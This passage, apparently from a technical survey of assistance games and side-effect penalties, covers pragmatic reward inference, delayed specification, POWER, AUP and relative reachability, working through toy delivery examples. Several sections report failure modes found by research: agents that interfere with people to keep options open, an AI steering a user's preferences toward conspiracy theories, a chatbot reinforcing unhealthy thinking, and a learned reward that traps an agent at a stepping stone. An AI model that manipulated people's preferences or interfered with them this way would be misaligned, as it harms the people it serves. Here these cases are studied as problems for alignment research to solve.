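Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already objected that a robot may not know whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to decide whether it may walk on the grass. A person teaching the robot that grass is fine would walk on the grass, so a pragmatic robot that sees the person on the pavement concludes that grass is probably off limits. This conclusion is much too strong if the person was just going somewhere and happened to take the pavement.

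They prove that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is at least as bad as the opposite mistake in every game where human and robot share a payoff. The proof takes three steps:

- A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teaching human, so this pair does at least as well as a teaching human with a literal robot.
- Teaching is by definition an improvement for a human facing a literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot.
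- A literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so that pair does at least as well as a literal human with a pragmatic robot.

The block task fits this ranking. Suppose that 20 per cent of people want the low shape, the robot's prior matches, and everyone is perfectly rational. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |
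| Literal human | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does badly with literal humans because half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. This half makes up 40 per cent of all people, and the robot gives them all the low shape.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on human data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people recruited online moved through gridworlds with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants played for points. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were playing for points than the literal robot was with people who were teaching, as the theory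 predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. A more accurate model of behaviour wouldn't necessarily help, because Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward.

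Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome even when its model of them is wrong. The block task gives this some support. Anyone who learns how the pragmatic robot interprets a side block can get either shape, whereas someone who wants the low shape can never get it from the literal robot. But this changes the standard of success from how well the robot does with people as they behave now, which is Milli and Dragan's question, to what people could achieve if they understood the robot. Which matters more depends on whether users learn the convention quickly and whether early mistakes can be undone. The data from Ho and colleagues can't settle this, since participants were teaching another person and not adjusting to a robot that had misread them.

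### Learning a convention over many rounds

People and assistants that start without a shared convention might develop one through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this can work in a repeated game. In each round, the human sees the current preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both receive the same reward, which the assistant observes.

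The hard part is finding a good code. A human policy assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each human action. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. Ten preferences and five actions on each side give about 30 billion pairs. If there are more preferences than human actions, some preferences must share an action, and the human and assistant have to work out which ones can share with the least loss of reward.

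Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that 63 per cent grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to a tenth after 10,000 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree in advance how to encode the assistant's policies in sequences of human actions, the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

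This limit is for the worst case, and assistants may lose less than 37 per cent of the possible reward in ordinary games. In the block task, for example, a simple procedure finds the best code at once. The more serious restriction may be what the guarantee requires of the human, who must follow a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes its policy, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins and can't depend on what the assistant does.

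### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach and train an assistant with a model of how people behave. They test it on a building task in Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten block types. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The task has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct block placement or removal adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

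PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after extra tuning, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose an action. The search also updates the predicted goal after each simulated human action, so unlike QMDP, it doesn't assume that all uncertainty will vanish after one step.

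Working with a simulated human based on recorded play, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. It reduced the human's placements and removals from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with 16 people, who rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections, often removing the other wrong blocks after a person had removed one or two.

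Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and found that the choice mattered a great deal. The worst assistants came from the two models that treated people as rational or noisily rational maximisers of reward. These simulated humans completed about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, whereas real people completed 42 per cent. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. These results are evidence against relying on the exp(βQ) rule in a complex task, although the two worst models were also far more skilled than real people, which may have harmed the assistants as much as the rule did.

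The study provides less evidence about caution. A misplaced Minecraft block takes one action to remove, so an assistant can guess and wait for a correction. A robot can't learn this way when a wrong guess may break a vase.

### Mistaking means for ends

A robot can mistake the kind of goal behind a person's action. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want for what they lead to. An assistant should cook more vegetables if Alice enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

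The Q-value update allows for this in principle, because Q includes future reward. But a common method of reward learning has people compare short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the reward inside each clip. If people also consider what will happen after the clip ends, the method attributes that future reward to the clip's states. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward function equals the value function V plus a constant, even with unlimited data. With this reward function, the robot treats a promising position as if it were the goal.

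Even slight confusion between instrumental and terminal goals can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an instrumental state with reward −1, reaches a terminal goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 instead of −1 to the instrumental state, staying there earns a learned reward of 5 per step, while cycling earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

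The example depends on a valuable goal that the agent can't revisit often and a stepping stone where it can remain. Marklund and colleagues find both in earlier experiments with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder because the learned reward function rewarded it for being about to succeed. They acknowledge that their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real environments, so the theorem doesn't show how common the failure is.

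### How reliable the signal must be

In the delivery example, waiting was worth 8.1 at even odds and the detour 8, on the assumption that the human's next action would reveal the reward. Suppose instead that the action gives a signal that is correct with probability r under either reward, and that no later signal comes. If the signal points to A, the robot takes the shortcut, provided r is above 0.8. If it points to B, the robot takes the detour. Waiting is then worth

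0.5 × 9r + 0.5 × 7.2 = 4.5r + 3.6.

This exceeds 8 only if r is above about 0.978. A signal that is right 95% of the time makes waiting worth only 7.875. If the human chooses between two actions by the noisily rational rule, and the right one is better by the same amount Δ under either reward, then r = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and the threshold is βΔ > 3.78.

The threshold is so high because waiting had an advantage of only 0.1 to begin with. At q = 0.8, where waiting helps most, r needs to exceed only 0.778. At even odds with a discount factor of 0.996, the threshold is 0.806. Higher stakes raise the threshold. If breaking the vase returned −100 under B, waiting would beat the detour only if the signal were correct with probability above 0.998.

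An inference ceiling can make waiting not worthwhile even when the human makes no mistakes. Suppose that, after the robot waits, the human stands either by the vase or by the door. A literal human who wants the vase intact stands by the vase, and one who cares only about speed picks either place at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, the robot sees the human by the door a quarter of the time and takes the shortcut for 9. Otherwise it takes the detour for 7.2. Waiting is therefore worth 7.65 on average, less than the 8 from taking the detour at once. If the human is teaching and stands by the door whenever speed is all that matters, waiting is worth 8.1 again. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher waits and loses 0.35 compared with taking the detour at once. If it wrongly expects a literal human, it takes the detour and misses a gain of 0.1.

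## When the reward is revealed later

A person may take much longer than one step to reveal the reward, because they are out of the room or haven't yet thought about the vase. Turner and colleagues study this case in their delayed specification game. The human says nothing for some time and then states the whole reward function at once, and the assistant has to decide what to do in the meantime.

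In one of their everyday examples, a driver with no passenger yet can move to a place where they can quickly reach many likely passengers. In the other, the staff of an empty restaurant can prepare for a range of likely orders before customers usually arrive.

### The assumptions of the game

This is an assistance game in which the human's message arrives at a random step t. Reward depends only on the state, and the human can convey a complete reward function in a single turn. Four further assumptions make the game much simpler than most assistance games:

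- Both players see the full state of the world at every step.
- The human's message doesn't change the world. The human can mention the vase but can't move it out of the way.
- The timing of the message doesn't depend on what the assistant does. The assistant can't bring the message forward by asking, and it can't block it.
- The assistant learns nothing about the reward before the message arrives, so even a long silence leaves its beliefs equal to the prior.

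Turner and colleagues admit that their model of the human is simplistic, but think it captures many real situations. The last two assumptions are the hardest to accept. A person who wants the vase intact would probably shout as soon as the robot turned towards it. The robot's movement would then affect when the message arrived, and if the person stayed silent as the robot approached, that would be evidence that they didn't care about the vase.

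Once the message arrives, the assistant should follow an optimal policy for the stated reward, as in the one-step case. The open question is what it should do before then. Turner and colleagues use the term "prefix policy" for the assistant's policy restricted to histories in which the human has not yet spoken.

### Reward before the message and ability after it

To find the best prefix policy, suppose first that the message arrives at step t and the true reward function turns out to be R. The assistant's discounted return is then

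R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + … + γ^(t−1) R(s_(t−1)) + γ^t V_R(s_t).

The assistant collects whatever reward its states give until the message arrives, and does as well as possible for R from then on. Since R does not influence the assistant's path before step t, averaging over the prior replaces each R(s_i) with R̄(s_i), the mean reward of that state under the prior, and V_R(s_t) with V̄(s_t), the expected attainable utility of the state where the message arrives. If the human's silence were informative, these averages would have to change from step to step, and the simple formula would fail.

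POWER is V̄ without the present reward, rescaled:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V̄(s) − R̄(s)).

The scaling factor turns a discounted sum over future steps into a weighted average, so if every state had a reward of 1, every state would have a POWER of 1. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) introduces the measure and proves that states with more options, in a precise sense, have more POWER.

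Rearranging the definition gives V̄(s) = R̄(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) × POWER(s). Turner and colleagues substitute this into the average return, multiply everything by 1 − γ, and average over when the message might arrive and where the assistant might be. The normalised expected return of a prefix policy is then

(1 − γ) × expected value of [R̄(s_0) + γR̄(s_1) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + expected value of [γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)].

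The first term is the mean reward the assistant collects up to and including the step when the message arrives. The second is the assistant's ability to pursue whatever reward the human reveals, discounted for the delay.

In one version of the delivery example, rewards are on states, the odds are even and the message is certain to arrive at step 1. A robot that waits has no reward by then, but its state has a POWER of 1, so the formula gives 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The detour gives a mean reward of about 8.9 at step 1 and leaves a POWER of 0, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 8.9 = 0.8. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the familiar values of 8.1 and 8. The robot should wait here because the second term for waiting is slightly larger than the first term for the detour.

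If every state has the same mean reward, the prefix policy can't affect the first term, so the assistant should only maximise discounted POWER at the moment the message arrives. Mean rewards are equal, for example, if the prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The same objective applies as γ approaches 1, because the factor 1 − γ makes the reward from any finite wait negligible compared with the reward from an endless future.

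If instead every state has the same POWER, the assistant should collect as much mean reward as it can before the message, since it will be equally able to help wherever it is when the message arrives. Every prefix policy is optimal when both conditions hold, and also when γ = 0, because then only the reward of the starting state counts.

### A constant chance of being told

The formula does not specify when the message arrives. Suppose that, starting at step 1, the human reveals the reward with a fixed probability p at each step until they have done so. The message then arrives at step t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, a geometric distribution, and the average wait is 1/p steps.

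Now consider a state s that the assistant reaches before it has heard anything. With probability p the message arrives there, and the rest of the game is worth V̄(s). With probability 1 − p the assistant collects the mean reward R̄(s) and carries on uninformed. On average, the state therefore contributes

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s).

The assistant receives this contribution only if the human hasn't spoken earlier. Each extra step therefore multiplies it by 1 − p as well as by γ, so the combined discount factor is γ′ = (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for R′ at this discount factor is an optimal prefix policy. The attainable utilities inside V̄ still use the ordinary γ, because they describe what happens after the message.

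A constant p also means that the assistant doesn't need to track how much time has passed. After ten steps without a message, the chance of one at the next step is still p, so the assistant faces the same decision whenever it is in the same state. It can therefore use a stationary policy, which chooses an action from the current state alone.

With other timing, this can fail even in the delivery example. Suppose the human will speak at step 1 with probability 0.95, and otherwise never. At even odds, waiting one step and then taking the detour if the human says nothing is worth 0.9 × (0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 8) = 8.055, which is better than delivering at once. But once step 1 has passed without the human speaking, the robot should take the detour immediately. The best action has changed even though the robot is in the same place and the vase is still intact.

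Turner and colleagues give another reason to use a geometric distribution. Among distributions over whole numbers of steps with a given mean, it has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least about the timing beyond that mean. A designer who knows only that corrections take about 20 steps on average should therefore set p to 0.05.

The result also makes the game much easier to solve. Solving general POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems this hard. Here, a planner can find the attainable utilities for each candidate reward, average them to get V̄, and solve one ordinary Markov decision process with R′ as its reward. If the prior covers infinitely many reward functions, the planner can average over a sample.

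Most of this simplification comes from the assumptions about learning. The assistant keeps its prior until the human's message and is certain of the reward afterwards, so the planner doesn't have to track any intermediate beliefs. Because p is constant, the planner doesn't have to track the step number either. If p varied but the human was sure to speak by some known step, the planner could add the step number to the state, but this would make the problem larger.

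An assistant's planning problem can be computationally hard even when the assistant learns almost nothing about the user's goal until the end. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study an assistant that sees everything except the user's goal. They prove that deciding whether it can achieve a given expected reward is still PSPACE-complete, even when the effects of actions are deterministic. In the games they construct for the proof, the user's actions give practically no information about the goal until it is too late to use it. These games resemble the delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues, except that the hidden goal also affects how actions change the state. In the delayed specification game, actions have the same effects under every reward function, so a planner can replace the unknown reward with its mean.

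The two kinds of assistant from the earlier examples are also limiting cases of the theorem. As p approaches 0, R′ approaches the mean reward and the discount factor approaches γ, so the assistant behaves as if it will never learn anything, like the robot that made office supplies. As p approaches 1, R′ approaches expected attainable utility and the discount factor approaches 0, so the assistant follows the one-step rule and chooses actions based only on the expected attainable utility of its next state.

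Turner and colleagues also rewrite R′ as the mean reward minus a penalty for lost attainable utility, in a form that resembles AUP.

### How long the delivery robot should wait

Suppose the delivery robot has even odds and a discount factor of 0.9. Let W be the value of waiting until the human speaks. After one step, the message has arrived with probability p, and the robot can then expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Otherwise it is back where it started. So

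W = 0.9 × [9p + (1 − p)W], which gives W = 8.1p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Waiting is worth more than the detour's 8 only if p is above 8/9, so the robot should wait only if it expects a message within about 1.1 steps on average. The table also shows the value of waiting at γ = 0.996, the discount factor in Turner's gridworlds.

| Reveal probability p | Average wait in steps | Value of waiting, γ = 0.9 | Value of waiting, γ = 0.996 |
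|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.10 | 8.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 8.01 | 8.96 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.36 | 8.93 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.26 | 8.65 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 1.91 | 7.94 |

At even odds, the threshold for any discount factor is p = 8(1 − γ)/γ, provided this is below 1. At γ = 0.996 the threshold is about 0.032, so a patient robot should be willing to wait about 31 steps on average for an answer worth only one extra point. Whether an assistant should keep its options open depends on both the delay and the discount factor. A designer who chooses γ to suit a learning algorithm also determines, perhaps without noticing, how long the assistant will wait for a person.

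The threshold also depends on the prior. Waiting helps most when the probability of reward A is 0.8, which lowers the threshold at γ = 0.9 to 5/9. Even then, the robot should wait only if it expects the message in less than 1.8 steps on average.

Waiting only one step doesn't help. A robot that waits once and takes the detour if it hears nothing can expect 0.9 × [9p + 8(1 − p)], or 7.2 + 0.9p, which also exceeds 8 only if p is above 8/9. Above that threshold, the robot does even better if it keeps waiting, consistent with the theorem.

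The same ranking follows from R′. In the version with rewards on states and p = 0.95, R′ is 8.55 for the starting state and about 8.89 for the state after a slow delivery, and the combined discount factor is 0.045. Leaving out the starting reward, which is the same for both plans, waiting indefinitely is worth 0.403 and the detour 0.400. These are the real returns of 8.06 and 8 multiplied by 1 − p.

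### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had derived a similar objective in a different way. Their agent has a known task, such as carrying a box across the room. They argue that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase.

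Their agent receives its task reward plus a bonus for being able to do future tasks:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ over tasks i of F(i) × V_i(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, V_i(s) is the attainable utility for that task, and β sets how much future tasks count. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, where 1 − γ represents the chance at each step that the current task stops and a new one begins. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent can reliably reach that state in n steps, V_i(s) is γ^n, and if it can't reach it, V_i(s) is 0.

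Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their theorem, with a uniform prior over reward functions that give 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The two differ mainly in the weight β. In the theorem, the weight on expected attainable utility relative to mean reward is p/(1 − p), which depends only on p. If p equals 1 − γ, this corresponds to a β of 1/γ, or about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. Krakovna and colleagues instead try values from 0.3 to 1,000 and choose the highest one that still lets the agent finish its task. A high β therefore gives future tasks more weight than their chance of arriving justifies.

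An older approach rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state, which is the same as having one possible future task. This works if the agent can finish the current task without doing anything irreversible, but some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Once the eggs are broken, the agent has lost the whole bonus, so the bonus gives it no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire. With many possible future tasks, the agent keeps some of the bonus after breaking the eggs and still has a reason to avoid the fire.

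However, rewarding the ability to do future tasks can make the agent interfere with other people. If a person is about to eat a meal, any future task that needs the food will soon become impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily this can happen in a world with two states. Doing nothing moves the world permanently from the first state to the second, and the agent can prevent this. The bonus favours preventing it whenever

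F(first) > (1 − γ) × F(second).

At γ = 0.99, the agent will leave things alone only if the second state is at least 100 times as likely to be the next goal as the first.

The delayed specification game can create the same incentive, because R′ rewards the assistant for stopping any event that would lower expected attainable utility. Whether this is a mistake depends on the prior. If the prior gives enough weight to the person wanting to eat, the assistant should leave the food alone. A uniform prior over goal states doesn't give it that much weight, and the game's assumptions prevent the assistant from learning anything about the reward by watching the person pick up a fork.

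Krakovna and colleagues solve the problem without adding information about preferences. They compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent earns credit for a future task only when both it and the imaginary agent have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the credit is the lower of their two attainable utilities. The agent therefore earns nothing extra by keeping the food for later, since the imaginary agent would have let the person eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds, this removes the incentive to interfere.

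They test the method in four kinds of gridworld. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person, and taking the dish off the belt counts as interference. In the others, the agent can break a vase, push a box into a corner as in Options, or get boxes permanently stuck while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of incidents per episode for agents that calculate the bonus exactly.

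| Bonus | Sushi (interference) | Vase (side effects) | Box (side effects) | Two boxes and two coins (side effects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent rewarded for returning to the start fails in the box world because even the good route leaves it on the wrong side of the box. It can push the box back but can't also return to its starting position, so it loses the bonus on either route and takes the faster one.

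Exact calculation ran out of memory in a world with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the attainable utilities could handle that world, but its agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. The neural network agent caused side effects in 12 per cent of episodes in the vase world and 22 per cent in the box world. The idea is easier to justify than to apply in larger worlds, because its protection depends on accurate estimates for tasks the agent has never been asked to do.

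### When preferences change

All these results assume that the human has one reward function throughout. If preferences can change, we might expect an assistant to take fewer irreversible actions, because even a correct estimate of the human's current preferences may later become wrong. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, an MIT thesis supervised by Hadfield-Menell, tests this idea in games with two or four locations. The goal moves between locations over time, and the robot can permanently remove a connection between them.

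When the human acts randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot takes more irreversible actions as the goal moves more often, but it rarely takes any when the human acts optimally. Changing preferences therefore don't automatically make an assistant more careful, though such small games can't show how common either pattern is elsewhere.

The delivery example suggests one possible reason. Suppose the human reveals the reward at the next step, but with probability c the human's preference is redrawn at even odds before the robot delivers. Waiting is then worth 8.1 − 2.25c, which is below 8 if c is above about 0.044. When preferences change quickly, what the robot learns goes out of date, so it has less reason to delay an irreversible delivery.

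The effect can also go the other way if the consequences of an action outlast the task. Suppose the robot makes one delivery per step forever, with the same returns and a discount factor of 0.9. Once the vase is broken, every delivery is worth 10 under A and 0 under B. If the robot knows the current reward is A and the preference will never change, it should break the vase, because this is worth 100 and always taking the detour is worth 80. But if there is a probability c before each later delivery that the preference is redrawn at even odds, breaking the vase is worth 50 + 5/(0.1 + 0.9c). This is less than 80 if c is above about 0.074, so the robot should then take the detour even though it knows the current reward is A.

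Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game and prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits if a later preference can depend on earlier rounds. But in their game, an action in one round never removes an option in the next.

An assistant may also change a person's reward function itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic reward MDP, in which an action can change the person's reward function as well as the world. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The first exposure has a reward of −100 under his original preferences, but each later one has a reward of 100 under his new preferences. If the system maximises total reward, judging each step by Bob's preferences at the time,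 and the interaction lasts more than two steps, its optimal policy is always to show him conspiracy theories.

The delivery robot could face a similar incentive. If only the human's reward at delivery counted, the robot would gain 2 points by taking the shortcut after persuading the human to stop caring about the vase, provided it could do that instantly. Judging every action by the human's initial preferences would remove that gain, but it would also commit the assistant to those preferences when the human had good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns because its user endorsed them at the start.

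They compare eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences may change. Each one either gives the assistant reason to influence people in undesirable ways or is so averse to risk that, in many settings, doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour. They still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people often help each other without a theory of whose preferences should count over time. Expected attainable utility doesn't provide such a theory either, because a prior gives the probability of each reward function but doesn't settle which of a person's successive reward functions the assistant should serve.

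## How attainable utility preservation computes its penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in the agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards. It needs no prior over what the human might want.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the method for designers who expect to make mistakes. The paper describes a repeated process in which designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers notice its flaws and supply a better one. The correction comes too late if, for example, a factory robot has already broken equipment that the corrected reward depends on. Nobody knows the corrected reward in advance, so AUP protects the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards instead. This makes sense only if an action that damages the prospects for the true reward usually changes the prospects for other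 rewards too.

### The AUP reward

With R for the proxy reward, ∅ for the no-op and n for the number of auxiliary rewards, the AUP reward for taking action a in state s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ over auxiliary rewards i of |Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅)|.

Q*_i is the optimal action value for auxiliary reward i, so the penalty is the average change in attainable utility compared with doing nothing for one step. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) and the 2022 paper on delayed specification by Turner and colleagues use this version. The 2019 version also divides by a scaling term.

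In the delivery example, take rewards A and B as the auxiliary set.

| Action | Q* for A | Q* for B | Change for A | Change for B | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 1 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values for waiting are the same as before, but here the robot doesn't expect anyone to reveal a reward. It calculates what it could get by pausing for one step and then pursuing A alone, or B alone. The calculation doesn't use the probability of A.

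Most of the shortcut's penalty comes from breaking the vase, which lowers the value the robot can attain under B by 7.2. The rest comes from a gain under A, where delivering now is worth 1 more than delivering a step later. The detour breaks nothing but still has a penalty of 0.9, because it rules out the fast delivery under A and brings the slow delivery forward by one step under B.

If A is the proxy reward and λ is 1, the AUP reward is 10 − 4.1 = 5.9 for the shortcut and 8 − 0.9 = 7.1 for the detour. Waiting has no penalty but only postpones the delivery, so the robot takes the detour.

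An agent that moves around all day would be useless if every step had a large penalty. The 2020 paper proves that actions the agent can easily reverse have small ones. Suppose every auxiliary reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from one state to another, or back, in at most k steps. The two attainable utilities then differ by at most

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

At a discount factor of γ = 0.996, a change that takes six steps to reverse can alter an attainable utility by at most about 5.9, out of a possible 250. When γ is low, even easily reversed changes can draw large penalties. Moving to a neighbouring cell can change an attainable utility by 0.4 per cent of its maximum at γ = 0.996, but by 50 per cent at γ = 0.5. In the 2019 experiments, low values of γ did lead to large penalties for ordinary movement. The best value in the Options world was about 0.996, and higher values did worse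 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-functions.

### From auxiliary rewards to a policy

The 2019 algorithm has six steps:

1. Choose the auxiliary rewards. In the experiments, the computer draws 30 of them by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Learn a Q-function for each one. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it moves its estimate of Q_i(s, a) towards R_i(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q_i(s′, a′) for any action a′).
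3. For each action, add up the absolute differences between its auxiliary Q-values and those of the no-op.
4. Divide the total by the scaling term.
5. Multiply by λ and subtract the result from the proxy reward.
6. Learn a policy for the resulting reward, using the same kind of update.

The agent carries out steps 2 to 6 after every move, so its early penalties are wrong because it hasn't yet learned what it could achieve for the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge to the right values if the agent explores enough and its learning rate shrinks in the usual way. In their experiments, the agent acts at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly takes the action it estimates is best for another 2,000.

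In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues apply AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, where neural networks have to estimate the Q-values. Training has two phases. An agent first spends a million steps learning a Q-function for the auxiliary reward. The researchers then freeze that Q-function and train a new agent on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, raising λ gradually so that the agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes large. AUP only affects the final policy, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

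### The scaling term

If a designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by 10, the best policy for each one stays the same, but the unscaled penalty becomes ten times as large. To avoid this, the 2019 version divides the total change by

SCALE(s) = Σ over auxiliary rewards i of Q_i(s, ∅),

which is everything the agent could still achieve for the auxiliary rewards after doing nothing for a step. In the delivery example, this is 9 + 7.2 = 16.2. The total change is 8.2 for the shortcut and 1.8 for the detour, so the scaled penalties are about 0.51 and 0.11. Multiplying both rewards by 10 leaves them unchanged.

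Adding a constant to the rewards does change the penalties. Suppose the world carries on after the delivery, and the designer adds 1 to A and B at every step. At γ = 0.9, this adds 10 to every Q-value. The differences between actions stay the same, but the scaling term rises to 36.2. The penalties fall to about 0.23 and 0.05, less than half their previous size, even though the goals haven't changed.

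Turner and colleagues also describe using the penalty for some mild action as the scaling term, which avoids this weakness. If the detour were the mild action, the shortcut would have a scaled penalty of about 4.6 and the detour 1, whatever constant the designer added. But the designer then has to find an action that is reliably mild and never has a penalty of zero.

The later papers drop scaling and use the plain average. Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward then does not change the penalty in an environment that never terminates, but the designer must choose λ to suit the size of the auxiliary rewards. This makes values of λ from different papers hard to compare. In the delivery example, λ must be 8.1 times as large with the 2019 scaling term to have the same effect as without it.

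### Relative reachability

As the omelette example showed, an agent judged only on whether it can return to one state has no reason to avoid further damage once it can't. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that grows with the damage. As in their later bonus for future tasks, the reachability of a state is γ^N if the agent can reliably get there in N steps, and 0 if it can't get there. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the losses over all states y:

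d(s; s′) = average over y of max(reachability of y from s′ − reachability of y from s, 0).

AUP is more general than relative reachability. It would reproduce relative reachability if it counted only losses and had one auxiliary reward for each state, giving 1 when the agent first reached that state. But auxiliary rewards can also express goals that depend on more than reaching a state. For instance, they can count a large negative reward on the way to a state, which relative reachability ignores if the route is short.

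Relative reachability and AUP give different penalties in the delivery example, which we can reduce to three states: the robot still holding the parcel, a delivery with a broken vase, and a delivery with an intact vase. Waiting leaves all three states as reachable as before. Either delivery makes the starting state unreachable, a loss of 1, and rules out the other delivery, a loss of 0.9. The relative reachability penalty is therefore 1.9/3, or about 0.63, for both the shortcut and the detour. AUP assigns a penalty of 4.1 to the shortcut and 0.9 to the detour because reward B gives the broken vase a lower value.

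This tie depends on the task ending at delivery. If the robot could keep moving, it could reach more states with the vase intact, since it could break the vase later but could never repair a broken one. Relative reachability would then favour the detour too.

Exact relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, since the agent must know how reachable every state is from every other. A world with 1,000 states has about a million such pairs. AUP instead needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

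### Interference and offsetting

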